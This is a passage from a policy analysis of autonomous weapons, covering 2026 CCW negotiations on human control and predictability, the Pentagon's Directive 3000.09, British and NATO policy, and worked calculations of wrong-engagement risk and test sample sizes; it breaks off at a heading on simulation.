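The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This wording almost puts the foreseeability principle into legal form. Article 51's clause on weapons with uncontrollable effects mentions only limiting effects, not anticipating them, but the article's proportionality rule already depends on the civilian harm an attack may be expected to cause. The draft's reference to circumstances ties the ban to particular uses of a weapon, much as the ICRC's 2021 proposal did.

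In the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Singapore's delegate sensibly argued that the ban does not require perfect prediction. On this view, the legal standard concerns what can be foreseen at the time of the attack.

The prohibition was still in the text in July, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it because it put the existing law on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. On 3 September, Russia asked to replace "prohibited" with "must not be used" in this paragraph and two similar ones, describing the change as stylistic. Norway agreed that the two versions had roughly the same force, but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it and many other states favour a two-tier approach, in which a future treaty would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The United States did not object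 to the substance of the first of the three paragraphs, on inherently indiscriminate weapons, but wanted significant edits to the other two, including the one on unanticipated effects.

The ban seems to have survived with the Russian wording. On the last evening, Turkey counted paragraphs 31 and 32 among those using "must", and Human Rights Watch did not list the ban among the things the final text had lost. But delegates had removed or merged a nearby paragraph since the previous day, so the July wording may not be what they agreed. The authoritative text is the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

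A related paragraph in the December draft told states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch cut it on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while a weaker "should" might undermine obligations that states already had. Germany, Austria, Brazil and others regretted the loss. Human Rights Watch says the final version also has no references to design and development. These deletions matter because designers decide much of what a commander can foresee, years before anyone launches the weapon.

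### The clause on predictability

The four requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were in the text only briefly. They were absent from the December draft but had been added by July. According to the ICRC, the July text also required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

Delegates debated the clause on 2 September. Mexico, Peru, Spain, Panama and Ukraine wanted to keep it. Ukraine's delegate called predictability and reliability a matter of common sense for any responsible user. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". That was a good amendment, because an unqualified demand for predictability might forbid every autonomous weapon.

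Britain's delegate raised the more technical objection that none of the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning. She added that engineers call a system "traceable" when its data and decision logic can be reconstructed, not when the officer responsible can be found. She suggested keeping only explainability in the disputed sentence, since another sentence already covered predictability and reliability. The next day's draft kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable", which dismayed Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining all four terms instead.

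All four were gone by the following night. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the report as a whole, but does not attribute this deletion to either. Austria complained the following week about fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought forward at the last minute, but did not name the delegations.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. A speaker for Utrecht University had argued on 2 September that much of the clause's substance was already elsewhere in the draft, because the ban on unanticipated effects required predictability and the provisions on testing and biased data concerned reliability. In den Bosch's later summary still describes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The exception is traceability, which the Utrecht speaker considered the least represented of the four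 ideas. The speaker proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. Without logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether an unexpected strike came from a sensor fault, a software error or a bad order.

### "Control and human judgment"

In December the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures that states should take:

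- **Command.** Weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- **Limits on use.** Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- **Stable instructions.** A weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
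- **Deactivation.** People can switch the weapon off in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **Place and target.** The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The last measure's restriction to military objects was gone by July. Read literally, that restriction would have kept autonomous weapons from targeting soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC wanted to restore a restriction to objects that are military by nature and add an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people. By September the explicit limit on the number of engagements was gone too. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked to restore it, with the ICRC's support. The limit is useful because the chance of a wrong engagement grows with every attack.

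The phrase changed in September to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the new order because some readers had taken the old phrase to require ongoing human control while a weapon was operating. Britain supported the change too, arguing that human mechanisms are only some of the controls on a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Greece also preferred the old order, but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that people exercise the control.

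The ICRC agreed with Israel that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but asked for human control over the weapon's effects in each attack. An Irish proposal went further, requiring people to remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore considered this impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. That objection is fair if giving effect to a judgement means intervening in each engagement, but weaker if a crew can meet the requirement by limiting the system's sector beforehand and shutting it down between raids.

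The more important disagreement was about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC considers them a minimum, all necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details can vary. Canada did not think they were existing or cumulative obligations, and wanted states to choose measures according to the context. Suppose an army sends a drone into a jammed area where nobody can switch it off. Under the ICRC's position, the drone would need a self-deactivation mechanism or something similar, whereas under Canada's a commander might decide that a small search area and a short flight were enough.

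The revised draft of 3 September also added "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors that people should consider. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference during intense fighting. The final report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. This goes further than the 2019 principles, in which states agreed only to retain human responsibility.

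### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide what should happen next. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were voting members of the CCW, more than half of its 128 members. But the CCW works by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

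The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST, a legal news service, the delegates instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Its delegate had explained this position more fully at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Outsiders would then have little basis for judging whether a state had kept enough control.

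In September, Turkey had also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and did not want "control" to mean constant direct supervision of a weapon. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. Austria had warned beforehand that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding disputes. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, a looser category than the one used for the September count of 76.

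Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The Swiss description is defensible because the group can now write an instrument rather than only report on one. But any government can still block the result at the end of 2028, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

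### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 is older and more specific. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, still cites the 2023 version. The directive's central requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

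The Pentagon left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. American diplomats have explained at the CCW that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill that role. The standard is weak because it does not let an officer judge when he has delegated too much.

The directive is much firmer about foreseeable behaviour. Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or request further human input. For example, if an officer sends a drone to search a valley for thirty minutes, it should not follow a truck into the next town.

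Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check whether the weapon meets the directive's requirements on human judgement, testing and safeguards against unintended engagements.

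Many weapons are exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, such as a missile that pursues a target its operator has selected. So are supervised autonomous systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or numerous for a crew to handle, as Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes. The exemptions also cover supervised systems that defend deployed drones, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a radio. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's general requirements, but its sponsors do not have to persuade senior officials outside their own service that it does.

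The strength of this arrangement is that named officials must consider a new weapon while engineers can still change it. Its main weakness is that the Pentagon reviews its own weapons, and outsiders seldom learn what the reviewers decided. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although a law passed in December 2023 requires it to notify the defence committees of changes.

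American plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command would not by themselves change these duties. A new command may change who requests, trains with and uses autonomous weapons, but its officers would still be bound by the directive, and their weapons would still need any approvals it requires. The command is more likely to increase the pressure to approve such weapons, because a command devoted to autonomous warfare will presumably request more of them, and sooner, than a service that has other ways to fight.

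### Britain, NATO and nuclear weapons

British policy, like American policy, relies on context, but it extends the requirement for human involvement across a weapon's whole life. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the defence ministry opposed systems that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement. That involvement may come through design, limits on use or supervision, so a person need not approve each shot. In 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, an internal directive on how its staff must put its AI principles into practice. Like the American directive, it binds its own ministry but not other states.

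NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for the responsible use of AI. They apply to advisory software as well as weapons, so they are broader than the CCW elements. One calls for people to be able to disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour. Others call for reliability, explainability and traceability, which the final CCW report omitted. The United States and Turkey accepted them in NATO, so probably not every objection in Geneva was to the ideas themselves. Governments often promise in a strategy what they would not put in a text that might become law. NATO's principles are not a treaty, and each member is responsible for applying them.

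The clearest promises about human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Both are political commitments with no means of verification, and Russia did not join either one.

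The 2022 commitment is broader than the 2024 one. If a machine-learning warning system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack and a president then ordered a nuclear strike, the president's personal decision would be enough to satisfy the 2024 wording. The 2022 commitment also covers what informs the decision, so people would have to be involved in assessing the warning before it reached the president.

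## Setting conditions of use so that effects can be foreseen

An officer may foresee quite well what an autonomous weapon will do to one kind of target, in one valley, over half an hour, but no officer can foresee everything it might do anywhere in a war. Armed forces can therefore make a weapon's effects easier to foresee by setting conditions of use, which limit the target types, area, duration, number of engagements and surroundings for which they approve it. This is often the easiest way to apply the foreseeability principle, because a commander can choose a smaller area without waiting for a better sensor.

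The fullest guide to this work is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. It draws on a June 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The report sorts control measures into three groups: limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and human supervision while it operates. A commander can put most measures in the first two groups in place before launch, and relies on them heavily when nobody can supervise the weapon closely.

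### What people must foresee, and how closely

Users of a weapon have to foresee its effects. They need to know more than its intended targets, though they don't need to understand its software fully. The ICRC expects users to understand the sensors, the target profile and the likely effects in the circumstances, including errors and enemy deception. If a munition recognises vehicles by their radar outline, its users should know which civilian vehicles have a similar outline, whether rain affects the sensor, and how the munition reacts to a decoy. They must also consider indirect harm they could reasonably expect, such as a hospital losing power because the explosion brings down a cable.

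Boulanin and colleagues use "users" to mean everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack. These people usually know different things that are needed to forecast its effects. A technical officer may know how often the sensor confuses two vehicles, an intelligence officer how many of those vehicles are on the roads, and the commander how much the target matters. Somebody has to combine this information before launch, and it is safest to name that person in advance. The designers cannot do this for the users because they don't know where and when the attack will take place.

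As for how closely, Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about the effects in the specific environment of use. They do not turn this into a number. It helps to separate three kinds of forecast:

- **Each action.** The munition will hit the third vehicle on the north road at 10.40.
- **A rate.** About one mission in fifty will end with an attack on a civilian vehicle.
- **A worst case.** If everything goes wrong, one mission could destroy one vehicle and kill everyone inside or close to it.

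The foreseeability principle does not require the first kind of forecast, but users need the other two. Suppose two weapons each go wrong in one mission out of fifty, but one carries a single small warhead and the other carries twelve. The second could repeat the error eleven times before anyone noticed. A commander who knew only the error rate would think the two weapons equally dangerous.

### What each limit does

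Restricting the type of target does the most to keep an attack lawful between activation and impact. The ICRC therefore proposes limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and incoming missiles. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, use or purpose, like a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge they are about to cross.

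Objects that are military by nature also tend to look less like civilian ones. The ICRC notes that a submarine's sonar signature and shape are unlikely to match a merchant ship's, whereas a utility truck full of soldiers may look just like one full of fleeing civilians. But the restriction is much better at preventing changes of status than mistakes of recognition, since a sensor may still confuse a tractor with a tank.

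A narrower target profile reduces mistaken attacks on objects that are not targets. For example, a munition might attack only if an object's heat, size, speed and radio signals all match the profile. But it will also miss more real targets, such as a tank parked under a tarpaulin with a cold engine.

Limiting the area in which a weapon operates reduces the number of things it can encounter and makes it practical for people to survey the ground beforehand. The older the users' information about a moving target, the larger the area the weapon has to search. CNAS describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon of the 1980s. It flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched everywhere the ship could have sailed since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles.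 After an hour the area is four times as large. The US Navy never used the missile in combat and has since retired it.

A limit on duration keeps the user's assumptions from becoming outdated, as they would if civilians drove into the area or soldiers surrendered. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want weapons that operate for long periods to have tighter limits of other kinds. The duration should be measured from when people last checked the area, because even a ten-minute search may rely on a photograph from the day before. Time in transit matters less, provided that the weapon cannot attack until it reaches the search area.

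Limiting the number of engagements caps the harm a weapon can do, and may give people a chance to notice its first mistake before it makes a second. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a rare numerical limit of this kind. It exempts some weapons from its ban, but only if they hold fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single object. The CBU-105 has 40, well over the limit.

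The number of engagements matters for proportionality too. Destroying a third radar may bring little advantage if the first two strikes have already opened a path for the aircraft. The ICRC accepts that users may judge strikes on several radars as part of one larger attack on an air-defence system. If the strikes are not part of a larger attack, each needs its own justification.

Users can control the surroundings by choosing a place without civilians or by keeping civilians out. Navies and air forces can declare exclusion zones, and armies can put up fences and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues suggest asking how predictable the environment is, how well users can observe it, whether they can control who enters, and whether an enemy can interfere. The answers may all be favourable for an empty stretch of sea but will probably all be unfavourable for a city under attack.

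Fences and signs failed to protect civilians adequately from anti-personnel landmines, which most states banned in 1997. Ignoring a warning also does not make someone a lawful target. Planners can program a list of places that the weapon must not strike, but the list covers only mapped places, so it can include a hospital but not the ambulances driving to and from it.

Finally, a weapon needs a way to become harmless after use. Deactivation makes it inert, while self-destruction blows it up, which may endanger people underneath. A 1907 treaty already required unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that people cannot switch off to have self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup that deactivates them if this fails. The mechanism should not depend on a radio signal, since an enemy may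 jam the signal. It also does not prevent mistakes the weapon makes before the time runs out.

These limits can partly make up for one another. A user who cannot keep civilians out of an area might shorten the search and narrow the target profile. The SIPRI–ICRC workshop found no single combination of limits that suits every mission. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most combat, because conditions change too much. But they accept that an attack on objects may not need live supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits make the user sufficiently certain that no protected person or object is at risk.

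### A worked example

Suppose an army wants to send a loitering munition, a small drone that circles while it searches and then dives onto its target, to find a vehicle carrying a military radar. The area also has, on average, two civilian vehicles per square kilometre that look similar, such as television vans with rooftop dishes. Each time the munition encounters one of them, there is a 0.1% chance that it will attack. How testers could establish that rate is a separate problem.

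An area of 100 square kilometres contains 200 such vehicles. If the munition meets each of them once and never meets a real target, the chance that it engages none of them is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of a wrong engagement. For *n* vehicles and an error rate of *p*, the chance of a wrong engagement is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the results for two areas and two error rates.

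| Chance of attacking each civilian vehicle | 100 square kilometres (200 vehicles) | 10 square kilometres (20 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 18% | 2% |
| **1%** | 87% | 18% |

A munition that correctly identifies 99.9% of civilian vehicles still has almost a one in five chance of attacking one on the larger mission. An officer who asks only about accuracy will miss this risk, because it also depends on how many civilian vehicles the munition encounters.

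The two 18% figures show that searching a tenth of the area reduces the risk about as much as cutting the munition's error rate to a tenth. A commander can shrink the search area on a map, while engineers may need years to achieve that accuracy. Commanders can also calculate the search area from the risk they will accept. If they accept at most a 1% chance of a wrong engagement, the munition can encounter no more than ten civilian vehicles at the lower error rate, which limits the search to five square kilometres. At the higher rate, it can encounter only one, which limits the search to half a square kilometre.

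However, a smaller search is also less likely to find the radar. If the radar could be anywhere in the 100 square kilometres, a search of ten will find it only one time in ten. A headquarters might respond by sending ten munitions to ten neighbouring areas, but the chance of at least one wrong engagement then climbs back to 18%, and the worst case is ten destroyed vehicles instead of one. Reducing the area helps most when people know from intelligence where to look, because the risk then falls with little loss in the chance of success.

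The 18% estimate is cautious because it assumes that no real target is present. Suppose instead that there is one radar vehicle, equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of vehicles, and that the munition always recognises it. The munition will then often hit the radar before encountering all the vans, and the figure falls to about 9%. Planners should still keep the higher figure in mind, because the radar may have left.

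A longer operating time can raise the risk again, even if the area stays the same. Suppose 20 similar civilian vehicles are in the smaller area at the start and another 20 drive into it every hour. In half an hour the munition could meet 30 of them, with a 3% chance of a wrong engagement. In four hours it could meet 100, with a chance of nearly 10%.

The hypothetical search area is small compared with those of some real designs. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was planned to search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. With the same assumed traffic and the lower error rate, a search that large would have a 27% chance of a wrong engagement. The traffic and error rate are not the system's actual figures, but the result helps show why the Pentagon's leaders worried about larger search areas. CNAS notes that a data link could have solved the problem by letting people intervene,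 though it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

### When errors have a common cause

All these figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle does not change the chance of a mistake about the next. This is often unrealistic. The ICRC notes that darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures can affect a sensor, and each could affect its readings of every vehicle in the area.

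Suppose that the munition never makes a mistake in dry weather but attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets in rain, and that it rains one day in ten. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but over 100 square kilometres the chance of at least one wrong engagement is zero on a dry day and 87% on a wet one. The average over all days is about 9%, half the figure from the calculation that assumed independent errors.

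Correlated errors concentrate the harm and make the average a poor guide to any particular day, even when they do not make a wrong engagement more likely. Suppose an army launches ten of these munitions on one day, each over its own 100 square kilometres. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about two wrong engagements, and the chance of all ten munitions hitting civilian vehicles is less than one in 20 million. With the rain problem, nine days in ten pass without a mistake, but on a wet day the army should expect eight or nine wrong engagements, and there is a 24% chance that all ten munitions hit civilian vehicles.

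In this example, an officer who knows about the rain can remove the risk by adding a condition of use that prohibits launches in wet weather. If the officer knows only the average error rate, they cannot do this and may not realise that there is anything to ask about. The common cause might also be a type of vehicle. If the sensor misidentifies one model of van every time, the most dangerous place in the district may be the garage of a company that owns a dozen of them. Planners who find such a pattern can exclude the garage or change the target profile. Until then, they should plan for the error rate on a wet day rather than the average rate.

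### Phalanx and Harpy

Existing autonomous weapons vary greatly in how tightly their users limit them. Phalanx, the American ship defence gun, is tightly limited. It uses radar to track fast objects approaching the ship and fires at them during the last couple of kilometres of their flight. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, has looser limits. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it circles there until it detects a signal that matches its stored library. It then dives at the transmitter and explodes.

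| Limit | Phalanx on a warship | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| **Target type** | Fast objects approaching the ship | Transmitters whose signals match the library |
| **Area** | A couple of kilometres around the ship | A search area that may be hundreds of kilometres from the launcher |
| **Duration** | Seconds for each engagement | Up to several hours of searching |
| **Number of engagements** | Several, until the crew stops it or it runs out of ammunition | One, since the attack destroys the munition |
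| **Surroundings** | Usually open water that the crew can watch | Whatever is near the transmitter |
| **Human intervention** | The crew can hold fire | In the original version, no operator confirms the target |

Phalanx's limits make its effects fairly easy to foresee, because the crew share its surroundings and very few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. Accidents are still possible. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. The surroundings were the condition that failed, because a friendly ship was in the gun's line of fire. When the US Army adapted Phalanx to defend bases on land, it used ammunition that destroys itself in the air, because missed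 rounds would otherwise fall on people instead of into the sea.

Harpy is constrained in some respects. It makes only one attack, which limits the worst case more firmly than anything on Phalanx does, and a military radar is a military objective by nature. But Harpy homes in on a transmitter's signal, which is the same whether the radar is in an empty desert or beside a block of flats. Whoever launches it cannot judge the expected civilian harm without knowing where the enemy might have put its radars. An enemy crew can also switch off their radar and leave the munition circling, which gives the situation below more time to change.

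A commander could use Harpy under much narrower conditions. The crew could load only the signals of one military radar, send Harpy to a stretch of desert they had photographed that morning, and limit its search to twenty minutes. They could also choose Harop, a later, related weapon with a camera, whose operator can approve or abort the attack. Phalanx is usually used under narrow conditions, but a ship's captain could loosen them by leaving it in automatic mode in a busy harbour.

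According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly in places without civilians, and supervise almost all of them in real time. Phalanx is a typical example. But the ICRC also sees armed forces starting to use these weapons against more types of targets and in more situations, as with loitering munitions, so current practice is weak evidence of how tightly commanders will limit them in future.

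### Who should set the acceptable figure?

Somebody has to decide whether an 18% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is too high, and whether 2% is low enough. Engineers can estimate the figures, but they have no special authority to decide what risk a stranger in a television van should bear. The commander knows best how much destroying the radar matters, since it might be guiding missiles at a convoy, but is also under pressure to destroy it and usually answers to people who want the same thing. The van drivers have no say in the decision, although they have the most at stake.

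The decision is probably best divided between a defence ministry and its commanders. The ministry, advised by lawyers and testers, would set a ceiling for each kind of mission in peacetime, before anyone urgently needed the weapon. Commanders could lower the ceiling but not raise it. They would still have to judge each attack, because a mission below the ceiling may be disproportionate if the vans are full or the target is of little value. CNAS insists that people take responsibility for any significant uncertainty in a weapon's behaviour. That responsibility is easier to enforce if a named official has signed for a particular figure.

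States have largely agreed on the kinds of limit, but not on any such figure. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit target types, duration and scope. The group did not specify how many minutes or square kilometres, and the 2026 elements did not settle the matter either.

Part of the reason is legal. Proportionality depends on the value of the target as well as the expected harm, so a risk that is acceptable to stop a missile attack on a city may be unacceptable if the target is a broken radar. Distinction makes it even harder to agree on a figure, because the law forbids attacks on civilians outright. Governments may fear that a published ceiling of 2% would look like permission to attack the wrong vehicle in one mission out of fifty.

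Choosing what to count is also difficult in practice. The munition in the example has an error rate of 0.1% per vehicle, 2% per small mission and 18% per large one. A manufacturer would advertise the first figure and critics would prefer the last, though both are accurate. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that writing technically detailed criteria for human control may be difficult and even counterproductive, and they favour rules about types of weapons and circumstances of use.

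Numerical standards are possible, however. In 1996 the CCW's amended protocol on mines required that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery, should fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in a thousand could still work as a mine after 120 days. States could agree on these figures because a timer's failure rate depends mostly on the mine, and testers can measure it on a range. The chance that a weapon will engage the wrong target also depends on the traffic, the weather and the enemy, so a single worldwide figure would mean something different in every district. The mine standard also did not address whom a working mine might kill in its first 30 days, and most states soon decided that a ban was better.

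National ceilings avoid some of these problems, because a ministry can set different figures for the open sea and for farmland. With an 18% risk of a wrong engagement, the officer in the example could hardly claim reasonable certainty that the munition would spare the vans. At 2%, the officer could arguably claim it if the target is important, the error rate is sound, and the errors have no common cause the officer has overlooked. But the ceiling should cover the whole campaign as well as each mission. If the army flies fifty missions with a 2% risk each, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is more than 63%, even if every officer stays within the limit.

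## Testing whether behaviour is foreseeable

In the worked example, the loitering munition had a 0.1% chance of attacking each civilian vehicle it met, and every mission risk was calculated from that figure. In practice, somebody has to measure this error rate, because a commander who relies on an untested one is guessing at the risk even if the calculations are careful.

Testers also need more than an error rate. In the UNIDIR report, Holland Michel distinguishes three senses of predictability: whether a system performs as it has before, whether people can anticipate its individual actions, and whether they can anticipate the effects of using it. Harpy, for example, might perform identically in every test while its crew cannot anticipate which transmitter it will attack. Laboratory tests mostly address the first sense, although the foreseeability principle is mainly about effects.

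### From legal review to retesting

Legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I should start first and finish last. Lawyers can reject a bad idea on paper, such as a drone meant to attack anyone carrying a long object, but they cannot clear a weapon until they know how it behaves. The ICRC expects a reviewer to be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use. A typical review has five steps:

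1. Describe the weapon, its targets and its proposed conditions of use.
2. Check whether any treaty bans that type of weapon.
3. Decide whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, or is impossible to direct at military targets.
4. Ask the testers how it behaves in the proposed uses.
5. Approve it, reject it, or approve it under narrower conditions.

In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre do this work. The fourth step depends on the other stages of testing:

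| Stage | What it can show | Who usually signs it off in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal review** | Whether the law forbids some or all uses | Lawyers in the service buying the weapon |
| **Laboratory tests** | How often the software misreads stored sensor data | Government development testers, who also see the developer's results |
| **Simulation** | How the system behaves in many situations, including dangerous ones | The official who accredits the simulator for that purpose |
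| **Field trials** | How the complete weapon and its users perform in realistic conditions | The service's operational test agency |
| **Adversarial trials** | How an enemy could deceive or disable the weapon | The same agency, often with a separate attacking team |
| **Retesting** | Whether earlier evidence still applies after a software change | The programme manager, who sets the triggers, and the lawyers if a new review is due |

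For the programmes it oversees, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also approves the test plans.

Laboratory tests cost little to run, but developers can easily make them too simple. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, addresses this by dividing the data into four sets. Developers train the software on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It must share no examples with the other sets, and it must include both new and familiar kinds of example. Without such a set, developers who keep adjusting the software to do better on a known test may raise its score without improving it at anything else.

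The choice of score matters too. Suppose a test contains 10 military radar vehicles and 990 civilian vehicles, and the software picks 9 of the radar vehicles and 10 of the civilian ones as targets. It has classified 989 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its accuracy is 98.9%. But 10 of the 19 vehicles it picked are civilian, so its "precision", the share of picks that are right, is only 47%. Its "recall", the share of real targets that it finds, is 90%.

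Field trials can reveal faults that appear only when all the parts work together. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The failure is typical of what laboratory tests miss, although these boats were not choosing targets. Engineers often shrink a model to fit the small computer on a weapon, so the version on the weapon may behave differently from the one in the laboratory.

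Users should take part in these trials because their performance gives unusually direct evidence of foreseeability. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should measure how well users can predict the system's actions and whether users notice when it leaves the conditions it handles well.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers want to show that the munition attacks fewer than one in a thousand civilian vehicles. They fly it past such vehicles with no warhead and count how often it tries to attack. If its error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 5% after about 2,995 passes. If the munition makes no mistakes in that many passes, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, because a munition with a higher rate would get the same result less than one time in twenty.

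The testers need about 4,740 trials to support the same conclusion if one failure occurs, and about 6,300 if two occur. They should decide beforehand how many failures they will allow. If they keep adding trials after each failure until the result looks good enough, their real confidence will be lower than 95%.

If *n* trials run without an error, they show that the error rate is below approximately 3/*n*. The table applies this to the smaller mission in the earlier example, in which the munition meets 20 civilian vehicles.

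| Clean trials | Error rate shown to be below | Chance of a wrong engagement on the mission at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 3% | 46% |
| **299** | 1% | 18% |
| **2,995** | 0.1% | 2% |
| **29,956** | 0.01% | 0.2% |

A hundred flights without a mistake cannot rule out a 1% error rate, because a munition with that error rate would still have a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a mistake.

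The standard also often fails weapons that meet the requirement. A munition with an error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted figure, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. Even at 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to argue for fewer trials, and a defence ministry that wants a weapon that will reliably pass has to buy one much better than it requires.

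All these numbers are correct only if the trials are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for engagements. Suppose testers fly 100 passes a day for 30 days. The passes on one day share the same weather, light and probably the same few vans. If these conditions made all of a day's passes succeed or fail together, the test would amount to 30 trials, and a result with no errors would show only that the error rate is below about 10%. Usually the passes are only partly correlated. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,000 passes are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, enough to show an error rate below roughly 1.1% if there are no errors.

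Testers can make better use of test flights by varying the conditions, but there are too many combinations to try them all. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces among the factors, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. The department's companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

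One response is combinatorial testing, which covers the interactions between a few factors at a time. Ten factors with four settings each have about a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. These trials would probably catch a sensor that fails whenever low sun coincides with wet roads, but they might miss a fault that also requires a white van. Because testers choose the combinations deliberately, the share of trials that fail does not estimate the error rate in use.

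A ministry needs about 30,000 error-free trials in total to show that a weapon's error rate is below 0.1% in each of ten sets of conditions. Few ministries will pay for that many, and the rest must either accept a weaker claim or approve the weapon for fewer conditions. The cost of testing is therefore a reason to approve weapons only for narrow conditions of use.

### Simulation

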